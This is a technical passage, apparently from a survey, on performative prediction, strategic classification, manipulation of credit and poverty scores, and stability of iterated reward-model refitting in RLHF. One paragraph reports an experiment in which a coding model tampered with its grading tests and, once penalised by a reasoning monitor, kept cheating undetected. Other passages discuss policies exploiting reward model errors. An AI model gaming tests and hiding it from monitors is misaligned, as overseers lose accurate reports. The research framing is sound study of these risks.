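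A small distance between the stable and optimal models guarantees a small difference in performative risk only if there is also a limit on how steeply that risk can change. Suppose the learner measures the same parameter in hundreds, so that it ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. The two models are now 0.1 apart, but their losses still differ by 30, because only the units have changed. In the new units γ is 10,000, and a tiny change in the parameter has a large effect on the loss.

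### Minimizing performative risk directly

Minimizing performative risk requires knowing how the data would respond to models that have not been deployed. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) includes a pricing example. Suppose a shop can charge any price p from 0 to 5 and sells 10 − 2p units. If it treats last month's sales as fixed, a higher price always looks better, so it raises the price to 5 and sells nothing. The best price is 2.5, which brings in revenue of 12.5.

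Their method, *performative gradient descent*, adds the effect that refitting leaves out. The slope of revenue is the current sales plus the price times the change in sales per unit of price. The shop can estimate that change from its sales at earlier prices. If it sold 4 units at a price of 3 and 2 units at a price of 4, sales fall by 2 per unit of price. At a price of 4 the slope is therefore 2 − 4 × 2 = −6, so the shop should lower its price.

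The learner must know the general form of the data distribution, for example that it is normal with a mean that depends on the model in some unknown way. It also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. The deployed models must differ enough for the change in the data to stand out from sampling noise, but not so much that the response itself changes between them. The convergence proof assumes that the performative risk is convex.

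In a simulated spam filter, the method's performative risk was about 9% lower than that of *repeated gradient descent*, a form of retraining that takes one gradient step per deployment. In a simulated regression problem, it was less than a tenth of that of repeated gradient descent. In both simulations, the population's response had the form the method assumed.

Miller and colleagues' *two-stage* method first learns how the population responds, then chooses a model. They study *location-scale* responses, in which a model shifts and stretches a base population by amounts that are linear in its parameters. When the model only shifts the population, the learner first deploys randomly chosen models and uses least squares to estimate how the data move with the parameters. It also repeatedly deploys the model with all parameters set to zero, which causes no shift, to sample the base population.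 It can then calculate which model would do best without further deployments.

This calculation is easiest when the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex for ε up to γ/(2β), provided that the data produced by a blend of two models never has a higher expected loss than the same blend of the two models' data. For some location-scale responses, the risk is convex no matter how strong the response is. One example is forecasting an election margin under squared-error loss when the forecast discourages people from voting.

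With d parameters, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk. General-purpose search, which uses only the loss of each deployed model, needs about d²/Δ². For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two-stage method needs 1,000 samples and general-purpose search needs a million. But a bank using the two-stage method would have to judge real applicants with randomly chosen models, and its calculation could be wrong if the applicants' response is not linear.

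In the credit simulation, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples. At ε = 0.0001, it was more accurate than greedy and lazy deployment. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable models are significantly worse than optimal ones, but the two should be almost identical at this ε because applicants barely change their files. Slow training is a more likely explanation for the gap.

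A learner who already knows how the population responds may not need to experiment. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that when a model shifts the labels linearly in a known way, data collected before any deployment are enough to estimate every model's performative risk without bias.

### Exploring without a model of the response

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) assumes much less about the response. Its method requires only known upper bounds on the sensitivity ε and on L, the rate at which the loss changes with the data. The loss can depend very irregularly on the parameters. The paper measures success by *performative regret*, the total performative risk of the deployed models minus the total that the optimal model would have incurred over the same period. If the population has no memory, this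 equals policy regret.

Their algorithm uses the data from deploying one model to learn about others. The learner can compute the loss of any other model on the data it has just collected. If the two models are a distance r apart, the other model's performative risk differs from that loss by at most Lεr. Suppose the deployed model has a loss of 0.2, another model has a loss of 0.6 on the same data, and Lεr is 0.3. The other model's performative risk is then at least 0.3, so the learner can rule it out without deploying it. The algorithm spreads its trials over the remaining models, discards those that cannot be optimal, and repeats on a finer scale.

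The main drawback is that the method needs many deployments. After T deployments, the guaranteed gap between the final model and the optimum is proportional to T^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on d, which describes how many nearly optimal models there are and is at most the number of parameters. Halving the guaranteed gap takes 8 times as many deployments when d = 1 and 4,096 times as many when d = 10. For populations that shift linearly, Jagadeesan and colleagues give another algorithm whose total regret grows only in proportion to √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

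### Making people easier to predict

An organisation that minimises its own performative risk may harm other people by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows how a forecaster would do this.

One of their cases is a drug company that publishes a forecast of how often its drug works. Patients who expect more from the drug do better because of the placebo effect. Suppose the drug would cure 60% of patients without any influence from the forecast, and the actual cure rate is

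0.3 × forecast + 0.7 × 60%.

A forecast of 60% is then correct, but its expected squared error is 0.24 because individual outcomes vary. As with the biased coin, an exaggerated forecast makes the outcomes more predictable. Expected squared error is lowest at a forecast of 67.5%, which produces a cure rate of 62.25% and an error of 0.2378. The company overstates its drug's cure rate by more than five percentage points to reduce this error by about 1%.

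More patients recover in this case, but the same calculation gives a worse result for a drug that would cure 40%. The optimal forecast is then 32.5%, which lowers the cure rate to 37.75%. If the forecast had a weight of at least one half instead of 0.3, the company would do best to forecast that either everyone or no one will be cured.

The case for minimizing performative risk, rather than ignoring the response, is stronger when people act against a forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that road A is less busy than road B, and drivers move towards whichever road the forecast favours. Suppose also that their response is as strong as in the drug example but in the opposite direction. A forecaster who ignores the response predicts 60%, and the true chance falls to 54%. The forecast that minimizes performative risk is 54.4%, and the true chance then falls only to 55.7%. This forecast is more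 accurate and changes traffic less.

Minimizing performative risk compares less favourably with refitting over many rounds. Tsoy and colleagues prove that a refitting forecaster's error tends to zero whether the feedback is positive or negative. A forecaster who minimizes performative risk generally keeps a permanent bias, and planning over a longer period usually increases the incentive to influence the outcome. These results apply to yes-or-no outcomes with linear responses. They suggest that other forecasters would have the same incentive, but they don't show how strong it would be.

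*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) connects this incentive to market power. It defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's data that the firm can cause by choosing a different model, and proves that this power limits how much the firm can gain by anticipating people's responses instead of fitting its model to current data. A video platform with a lot of power could reward creators for making uniform videos, whose popularity is easier to predict, or recommend addictive ones. In a simple model, competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce this power to zero. The case for minimizing performative risk is therefore strongest for the organisations with the most influence over people.

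### Good fit, lowest risk and benefit to people

Three standards for a good model can come apart: low loss on the data it produces, the lowest achievable performative risk, and benefit to the people affected. For the drug that would cure 40% of patients, each standard favours a different forecast:

| Standard | Forecast | Cure rate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to its own data | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
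| Lowest performative risk | 32.5% | 37.75% | 0.238 |
| Most patients cured | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |

The last row counts only cures. A 100% forecast would also mislead patients choosing between drugs, so it may not be best for them overall.

Miller and colleagues suggest including such concerns in the loss, for example by adding a penalty for high default rates to a bank's loss. The penalty would not change the result of refitting, because it depends only on the data and not on which model the bank fits to them. A bank that anticipates how borrowers respond would take the penalty into account. In the drug example, if the company counts each cure as worth one unit of squared error, its optimal forecast rises to 70% and the cure rate to 49%. Refitting would still lead to a forecast and a cure rate of 40%.

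People may disagree about how much a cure is worth, or change their minds. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the usual formulation fixes the loss from the start, so trying a different loss means retraining from scratch. The paper describes a way around this for cases in which a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it is about. The learner estimates how likely each outcome is under each possible forecast, and can then choose forecasts for whatever goal it is given.

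## How people adapt to a classifier and what refitting then does

Performative prediction usually takes a population's response as given. Strategic classification derives it from individual choices. Brückner and Scheffer studied an early version in 2011, with spam filtering as an application, and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in 2016. A bank publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if it accepts file x and 0 if it rejects it. An applicant with true file x then submits the file x′ that maximises

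v f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where v is the value of acceptance and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing the file. The bank anticipates this and chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors after everyone has responded, which is the performative optimum when the loss counts errors.

Finding that rule is hard in general. Podimata (2025) reports in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for *separable* costs, where each file is assigned a number and the cost of switching from one file to another is the difference between their numbers.

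### Refitting a single cutoff

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Everyone can raise their score by up to 0.2 without becoming any more qualified, and will do so if it gets them accepted. If the bank sets a cutoff c, applicants with true scores between c − 0.2 and c raise their scores to exactly c. The bank then sees a fifth of applicants at the cutoff and none just below it.

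At a cutoff of 0.5, everyone who moved is unqualified, so the bank wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. A refit raises the cutoff to just above 0.5, because on the current data this rejects the bunch and almost nobody else. Applicants then bunch at the new cutoff, and the next refit raises it again. As the cutoff rises, the bunch contains fewer unqualified people and more qualified ones:

| Cutoff | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
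|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified people in the bunch (errors if accepted) | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Qualified people in the bunch (errors if rejected) | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

The cutoff stops rising at 0.6, where accepting the bunch and rejecting it both give an error of 0.1. If the bank can change the cutoff only in steps of 0.01, it gets there in ten refits. Nobody has an observed score between 0.4 and 0.6, so every cutoff in that range leads to the same decisions on the current data, and the next cutoff depends on how the bank breaks ties. If the bank keeps its old cutoff, it stays at 0.6 and goes on misjudging 10% of applicants. If it picks the middle of the empty range, the cutoff returns to 0.5 and starts rising again.

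A bank that anticipates the response sets the cutoff at 0.7. Applicants with true scores from 0.5 to 0.7 raise them to 0.7, nobody below 0.5 can reach the cutoff, and the bank makes no errors. Every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable, because no other cutoff does better on the data it produces. Refitting from 0.5 therefore stops at 0.6, the worst of the stable cutoffs. Refitting could also move the bank away from the optimal cutoff of 0.7, because any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7 would also make no errors on the data that 0.7 produces.

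The bank's perfect accuracy now requires two fifths of qualified applicants to inflate their scores. The *social burden* is the average cost to a qualified person of getting accepted. If raising a score by 0.2 costs as much as acceptance is worth, and smaller increases cost proportionally less, the burden is 20% of the value of acceptance at a cutoff of 0.7, 5% at 0.6 and zero at 0.5.

### Exact and imprecise responses

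The bunch and the empty range below it appear because every applicant knows the cutoff and responds to it exactly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves that exact responses always produce such a jump if anyone responds at all, but points out that real data often show none. In 2003, lenders commonly used a FICO credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, yet the distribution of scores that year looks continuous there. (Lenders also used other information and other cutoffs, which would blur a jump.) Yelp ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can post fake reviews to raise their ratings.

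Exact responses also make stability fragile. Suppose 10% of applicants never alter their scores. At any cutoff above 0.5, some of them are qualified but rejected, and the bank could accept them without added losses by lowering the cutoff to 0.5. But at 0.5, the bank still does better by raising the cutoff to reject the applicants bunched there. Refitting therefore moves the cutoff up to about 0.595, then back to 0.5, and repeats the cycle however the bank breaks ties. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-score setting like this, no cutoff is stable if the share of non-responders is strictly between 0 and 100%.

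Differences in cost do not solve the problem, because they affect who moves, but everyone who moves still goes to the cutoff. Imprecision about the target does help. In the *noisy response* model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, each person responds to the true cutoff plus a personal error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Some people overshoot and others fall short, so the bunch spreads out. With this response, a locally stable model always exists, meaning one where the slope of the error rate is zero or no small change reduces errors. Under mild conditions, one also exists when some people never respond.

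The improvement does not come from a smaller sensitivity ε, which is only about 0.4 in the cutoff example even with exact responses. Raising the cutoff by a small amount δ moves a fifth of the population by δ and makes a share δ of applicants give up and return to scores about 0.2 lower, for a total movement of about 0.4δ. The convergence theorem for mild responses still does not apply, because it requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and an error count is neither. A tiny increase in the cutoff can switch all the applicants bunched there from accepted to rejected.

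Noise limits a stricter measure of change, the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With exact responses, any change in the cutoff produces a distance of at least 0.2, because the whole bunch moves. With noisy responses, the distance is at most the change in the cutoff divided by 2σ. If σ is 0.1, raising the cutoff by 0.01 gives a distance of at most 0.05.

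If scores have a bounded range, that bound also limits ε for any cost of changing one's features. For a smooth, strongly convex loss, refitting then converges if the noise is large enough to bring the feedback ratio ρ below 1. When the loss counts errors, the theory guarantees that a locally stable model exists but not that refitting reaches it. In a simulation with 100,000 people, noise greatly reduced the oscillations that non-responders had caused.

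A bank that wrongly assumes exact responses will tend to be too strict. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all populations in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and a lower cutoff never hurts anyone. Under mild conditions, the optimal cutoff is highest when people respond exactly, and so is the resulting social burden. If more than half of the applicants in the example never altered their scores, the best cutoff would be 0.5, and a bank that chose 0.7 would burden qualified people and also make more errors.

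### Learning a rule one applicant at a time

A bank may instead start without data and learn after each decision whether that decision was right. If nobody games the rule and one of N candidate rules is perfect, the *halving algorithm* makes at most log₂N mistakes. It follows the majority vote of the rules that have not yet been wrong, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules.

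With a single score, a similar method works even when applicants respond. The bank considers the cutoffs 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, and always deploys the middle one of those still possible. If it accepts someone unqualified, the right cutoff must be higher, and if it rejects someone qualified, the right cutoff must be lower. The bank makes at most six mistakes, without needing to know how far people can raise their scores. Refitting does worse because it uses the altered scores as if they were the true ones.

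Files with many entries are harder. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) represent the possible changes as a *manipulation graph*, in which a line joins two files if an applicant can switch between them. Let Δ be the largest number of lines meeting at any one file.

Suppose an applicant with file A can switch to any of ten other files, and each of ten candidate rules accepts exactly one of those files, a different one for each rule. The bank follows the majority vote of the rules, and a qualified applicant with file A arrives in every round. Each of the other files gets only one vote in ten, so the bank rejects every file, and the applicant has no reason to switch and is wrongly rejected. Any candidate rule used alone would have accepted the applicant, who would have switched to the file that rule accepts. The bank therefore cannot eliminate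 any rule, and it repeats the mistake in every round.

Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by requiring fewer votes. Their algorithm accepts a file if at least a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. Each kind of mistake then eliminates at least that share of the rules:

1. If the bank accepts an unqualified applicant, it discards every rule that accepts the submitted file. The perfect rule is not among them, because no unqualified applicant can reach a file that it accepts.

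2. If the bank rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant had no accepted file within reach and so has not switched. At most Δ + 1 files were within reach, including the original, and each had less than a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the votes. More than a share 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules must therefore reject all of them, and the bank discards those rules.

The bank therefore makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. With ten rules and Δ = 10, the limit is 27, compared with 3 for the halving algorithm when nobody responds. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because for some graphs and rules every deterministic method can be forced to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes. Applicants who switch files hide their original ones, so the bank often cannot tell which rule its mistake counts against.

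If no candidate rule is perfect, a deterministic method may make Δ times as many mistakes as the best rule. Choosing rules at random can avoid this, but only if the bank draws the rule and reveals it before the applicant responds. If the order of applicants is fixed in advance, the bank's excess mistakes over T applicants then grow no faster than T^(2/3), up to a factor that depends on N. The method occasionally accepts everyone, which removes any reason to alter a file and lets the bank test all the rules on true files at once. If applicants respond to the probabilities before the draw, the bank can still make Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best rule. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, keeping the draw secret helps.

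These comparisons use policy regret, which this literature calls Stackelberg regret. Podimata cites Chen and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that in some classification problems, every algorithm with low external regret has Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and vice versa.

Better bounds are possible with more structure. The ordinary perceptron adjusts a linear rule after each mistake. A strategic version from 2021 makes a limited number of mistakes if a clear margin separates the true files of qualified and unqualified people, even when the learner does not know how hard it is for people to change their files. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) improves on the bounds of Ahmadi and colleagues, which used only Δ and N, with a measure that reflects the graph and the candidate rules together. Other work cited by Podimata shows that if the bank knows only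 that the graph belongs to some family, learning becomes harder by a factor roughly logarithmic in the size of the family.

### Gaming and genuine improvement

Unlike the changes discussed so far, some changes that raise an applicant's score also make the applicant better qualified. For example, someone who pays off debt to raise a credit score also becomes more creditworthy. Podimata distinguishes *causal* features, which change a person's qualification, from *proxy* features, which change only how the classifier scores the person.

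The distinction reverses the advice in the cutoff example. Suppose the extra 0.2 comes from real improvement. At a cutoff of 0.5, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 improves just enough to qualify, so 70% of applicants are qualified instead of 50%. At a cutoff of 0.7, people below 0.5 cannot get in and do not try, so only 50% are qualified. The bank makes no errors at either cutoff, so a bank that mistook improvement for gaming and chose 0.7 could not tell from its accuracy that it had kept a fifth of applicants from qualifying.

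Telling improvement apart from gaming requires knowing what causes what. Miller, Milli and Hardt showed in 2020 that designing rules that reward improvement and discourage gaming is as hard as working out the causal relationships in the data. Gaming can also be informative. If the applicants a lender wants can alter a feature more easily than others, the alteration identifies them, much as a hard-to-earn qualification can signal ability to an employer.

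### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use apps that estimate creditworthiness from how people use their phones, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) developed a rule that anticipates such behaviour. In its model, as in the credit simulation, people shift each habit in proportion to the reward for it and in inverse proportion to how hard it is to change. The rule puts less weight on habits that are easy to change. Differences between people matter most, because the rule could subtract a shift that was the same for everyone.

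They first compared this rule with refitting in a simulation designed to show how standard methods can fail. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Refitting on the latest batch alone alternated between high and low weights on the most easily altered feature. Refitting on all past data reduced the error to 8.4 by the second refit and 2.1 by the hundredth, but it took more than a thousand published rules to approach the 1.94 of the rule that anticipated the response. Even a rough model of the response avoided the worst early rules. A rule based on badly wrong cost estimates started with an error of 10.8, and two refits on accumulated data reduced it to 2.5.

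For the field experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. In some weeks the researchers paid participants to change one habit, such as sending more texts, and used the results to estimate costs. In others they offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that the participant had a high income. They randomly assigned an ordinary rule or one that anticipated gaming, and either disclosed the formula or kept it hidden. The typical errors in the payments, pooled over guesses about income, intelligence and phone activity, were:

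| | Ordinary rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. After disclosure, the rule designed to account for gaming had a 13% smaller error than the ordinary one. But the average payment was only about $3, and the disclosed results come from 252 participant-weeks under one rule and 216 under the other. The three phone habits in the income rule also explained only about 2% of the variation in income before anyone had a reason to change them.

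The responses fit the noisy response model better than exact best responses. Participants who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, both of which the formula rewarded, but the standard errors were 9 and 15. Those who knew only the goal made fewer calls and sent more texts, though these changes were also within the margin of error. The field experiment did not refit any rule to the altered behaviour, so it tests anticipation but does not show how refitting would have gone.

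The appendix to the newest version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), gives revised cost estimates. They imply that a reward of one US cent per action would lead an average participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about 2 more calls. Surveys may be a cheaper way to estimate such costs than an experiment. When the income rule is disclosed, the fitted model predicts an error of $3.88 for an ordinary rule, $3.64 for one that uses costs from a survey and $3.59 for one that uses costs from the experiment.

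### Officials and a poverty score in Colombia

Colombia's poverty index was manipulated much more precisely. From 1994, municipal officials interviewed households about their housing, education, income and other circumstances, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people.

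The central government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. When the researchers applied the same formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which a low score brought no benefit, the results showed no such drop. The researchers also found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month, and 97% of these people had scores below 47. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews in a single day, all with a score of 31.

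Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the national health and social security budget. Applicants could also lie or hide possessions, but the same staff entered identical answers for different neighbourhoods, which suggests that officials were responsible for much of the manipulation. The drop at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes.

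Officials who knew the formula and controlled the records could place scores almost exactly where they wanted them. Jagadeesan and colleagues note the same pattern in New York's high school exit exams. The number of scores jumped at the pass mark while teachers could adjust them, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms. But the scores of 31 show that people do not always stop at the cutoff. Once someone is inventing answers, a score well below 47 is no harder to produce than one just below it.

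Refitting would have been difficult in Colombia because the altered answers were the government's evidence of who was poor. A bank can eventually check its predictions against repayments, but the government had no later outcome to check the census against. In 2003 it introduced a new questionnaire with a new formula and kept the formula secret.

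## Whether a capable optimizer responds smoothly enough

The guarantee that refitting converges requires the sensitivity ε to be small enough. Loan applicants who alter a few entries in their files may well meet this condition. When developers refit a reward model with parameters θ, the policy they train against it may not meet it, because a small change in the scores can change which output scores highest.

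### How a trained policy depends on its reward model

Fix a prompt, and let r(y) be the score that the reward model gives to output y. Developers start from a *reference policy* π₀, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and look for the policy π that maximises

(average of r(y) under π) − τ KL(π‖π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produces. The weight τ determines how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

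At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective. The quantity r(y) − τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must therefore be the same for every output, which gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the full derivation. In physics this is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered it.

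### A bound on the sensitivity

Suppose a refit changes every output's score by at most Δ. To see how far the policy moves, let the scores change gradually, and write h(y) for the full change in the score of y. By the formula above, π(y) then changes at the rate

π(y) (h(y) − h̄)/τ,

where h̄ is the average of h under the current policy. An output becomes more likely if its score rises by more than the average.

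Adding up the sizes of these rates and halving the sum limits how fast the total variation distance between the old and new policies can grow. The result is the average of |h(y) − h̄| divided by 2τ. Since every h(y) lies between −Δ and Δ, that average is at most Δ. No event's probability can therefore change by more than

Δ/(2τ).

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a bound for policies that act over many steps and receive a bonus for randomness. With a single step, the bound reduces to the same expression.

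Now let G be the most that any output's score changes per unit change in θ, and let D be the diameter of the output space, the largest distance between two outputs (counting people's judgement of an output as part of it). In the earth mover's picture, at most a share Δ/(2τ) of the earth has to move, and none of it travels further than D. Since Δ is at most G times the distance between the two reward models,

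ε ≤ DG/(2τ) and ρ ≤ DGβ/(2τγ).

Refitting is therefore guaranteed to converge if τ is above DGβ/(2γ), the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and people keep judging the same output the same way. If each record compares two independently drawn outputs, the bound on ε doubles.

Distance between two texts has no natural unit, but the choice of unit is less important because the proof of convergence uses only the product Dβ, which bounds how much the loss gradient can differ between two records. A developer could measure that difference directly.

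### A loop with two answers

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, which the reference policy produces equally often. If A scores d more than B, the policy produces A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ)).

This is a logistic curve with slope 1/(4τ) at d = 0. The last column of the table gives the probability of A when it scores just 0.02 more than B.

| Penalty weight τ | Slope at zero | Probability of A at d = 0.02 |
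|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 55.0% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 88.1% |
| 0.001 | 250 | almost 100% |

To complete the loop, suppose people dislike both answers equally and give each a score of −1. The reward model has a single parameter and scores A at θ and B at −θ, so it can prefer one answer to the other but cannot represent that both are bad. With half the squared error as the loss, the best fit is the share of B in the data minus the share of A. Substituting the policy's response gives

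θ(t+1) = −tanh(θ(t)/τ),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. Here G, β and γ are all 1 and D is 2, so the bound guarantees convergence for τ above 1. Starting from a slight preference for A, the reward model's parameter develops as follows:

| Refits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 2 | 0.1 | −0.050 | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.006 | −0.003 |
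| τ = 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.197 | 0.375 | −0.636 | 0.854 | −0.936 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

At τ = 2 the reward model ends up scoring the two answers equally, which is the best it can do. At τ = 0.01 the policy produces only A, people mark A down, and the refit lowers A's score. This automatically raises B's score, so the policy switches to B, people mark B down, and the policy switches back to A. The bound is exact in this example, because refitting does not converge for any τ below 1 unless it starts at zero.

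### What happens as the penalty vanishes

As τ approaches zero, the logistic curve turns into a step, and the policy produces only the output with the highest score. A change that leaves this output on top has no effect, but the policy switches completely when another output overtakes it, much as applicants who know a bank's cutoff all move exactly to it. Xu proves that without regularization the policy jumps wherever outputs tie for the highest score. If the policy divides its probability equally among ten tied outputs, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can move it by 0.9 in total variation. Near-ties are common in language because the same answer can usually be worded in many ways.

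Xu sees such a jump in an OpenAI experiment in which a model training on coding tasks learned to tamper with the tests that graded it. The researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model then passed the tests honestly more often, but it still cheated, and the monitor almost never caught it. This is weak evidence of a discontinuity because, as Xu acknowledges, the size of the change in reward is unknown. A large change can produce a large shift even in a policy that responds smoothly.

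*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* concludes that the distribution map in this loop generally has no finite sensitivity, because small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the policy. This is too strong for a fully trained policy with a positive τ, since DG/(2τ) is finite when D and G are. But the paper's experiments used a τ of 0.0001, which gives a slope of 2,500 in the two-answer case, so in practice the theorem gives no guarantee there either. Training may also be less smooth than the formula implies, because it stops before the exact optimum and can end in different places from nearly identical starts.

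### Three meanings of capability

A more capable policy may be one that developers have optimized harder, that can do more kinds of things, or that is better at finding mistakes in its reward model. These kinds of capability affect different parts of the bound.

Harder optimization means a lower τ, and ε grows in proportion to 1/τ. Developers often use small values of τ. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on training image generators, sets it to 0.01 for creating images from text and 0.02 for editing them. Values of τ are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten.

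The effective penalty can also fall over time without anyone lowering τ. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that developers may use the previous round's policy as the reference instead of a fixed one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, if the reward model stayed the same, the optimal policy in round i would then be the one for a penalty of τ/i with the original reference. With τ = 0.1, ten rounds would concentrate the policy as much as a single round at 0.01. When the reward models differ, the policy depends on the sum of their scores. This helps in the two-answer loop, where the scores of successive reward models partly cancel and refitting converges for every τ above 0.5.

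D increases when the model can produce a wider range of outputs. A model that only writes short answers can produce a limited variety of records, whereas one that also runs programs and sends messages can produce records that change the next reward model in very different ways. If D doubled, the developer would have to double τ to compensate.

Better search for small scoring errors affects G, the largest change in any output's score. The formula for π(y) describes a policy whose training has found every output worth producing, whereas a weak policy has missed some. Suppose all outputs have the same score until a refit wrongly raises one by 0.5, and the reference policy produces that output once in 10²⁰ attempts. At τ = 0.01 the optimal policy produces it about 98% of the time, because exp(0.5/0.01) is roughly 5 × 10²¹. A policy that never discovers the error barely changes. G must therefore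 cover outputs that nobody has seen, and a weak policy's smooth response is poor evidence of how a stronger one trained against the same reward model would respond.

### Reward models without curvature

The bound also requires a positive γ, which neural reward models generally lack. Gauthier and colleagues assume strong convexity in their analysis of the loop and call it a crucial requirement. When developers fit a reward model to comparisons, even a convex loss can be flat in some directions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. A penalty on large parameters fixes this for convex losses, but a neural network's loss can also curve downwards, in which case the penalty must be strong enough to outweigh the downward curvature.

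Strong optimization may reduce the curvature further. When a policy concentrates on a few outputs, the new data contain little information about the scores of the others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on eight small, randomly generated base models in which nearly all outputs became valid but their variety fell towards zero.

The prediction-based theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues does not need convexity in the parameters, but a small τ is a problem for it too. For small changes in the scores, the chi-squared divergence between the two policies is about the variance of those changes divided by τ². So √ε is at least about 1/τ in the improved version by Khorsandi and colleagues, where the ratio is √ε · M/γ.

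### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse case, in which the learner refits a policy and the policy's environment responds. Their examples are a recommender system that changes its users' habits and a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians behave. For a language model in training, the environment includes the reward model.

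They describe a policy by its *occupancy* d, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted by a factor κ. Each refit chooses the occupancy with the highest total reward minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖². Suppose the rewards change by at most ε_r, and the probabilities of moving between states by at most ε_p, per unit change in d. Refitting then converges to a stable policy for the penalized objective if

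λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − κ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. As Mandal and colleagues point out, the learner can always choose a λ large enough to satisfy this.

The required penalty can be very large. With ten states, κ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that do not change, λ must exceed about 76,000. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the rewards would have almost no effect on a policy trained with this penalty. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and much smaller penalties may work in practice. But the penalty it requires also grows with the number of states, which for a language model is the number of possible texts. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to environments with a linear structure, where a method need not treat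 every state separately.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for optimal policies instead of stable ones, again with the help of a regularizer.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that sensitivity assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when other agents best-respond exactly. Mixtures of models need no such assumption in performative prediction with convex losses, but Mandal proves that they can fail in performative reinforcement learning if the environment's transitions respond to the policy.

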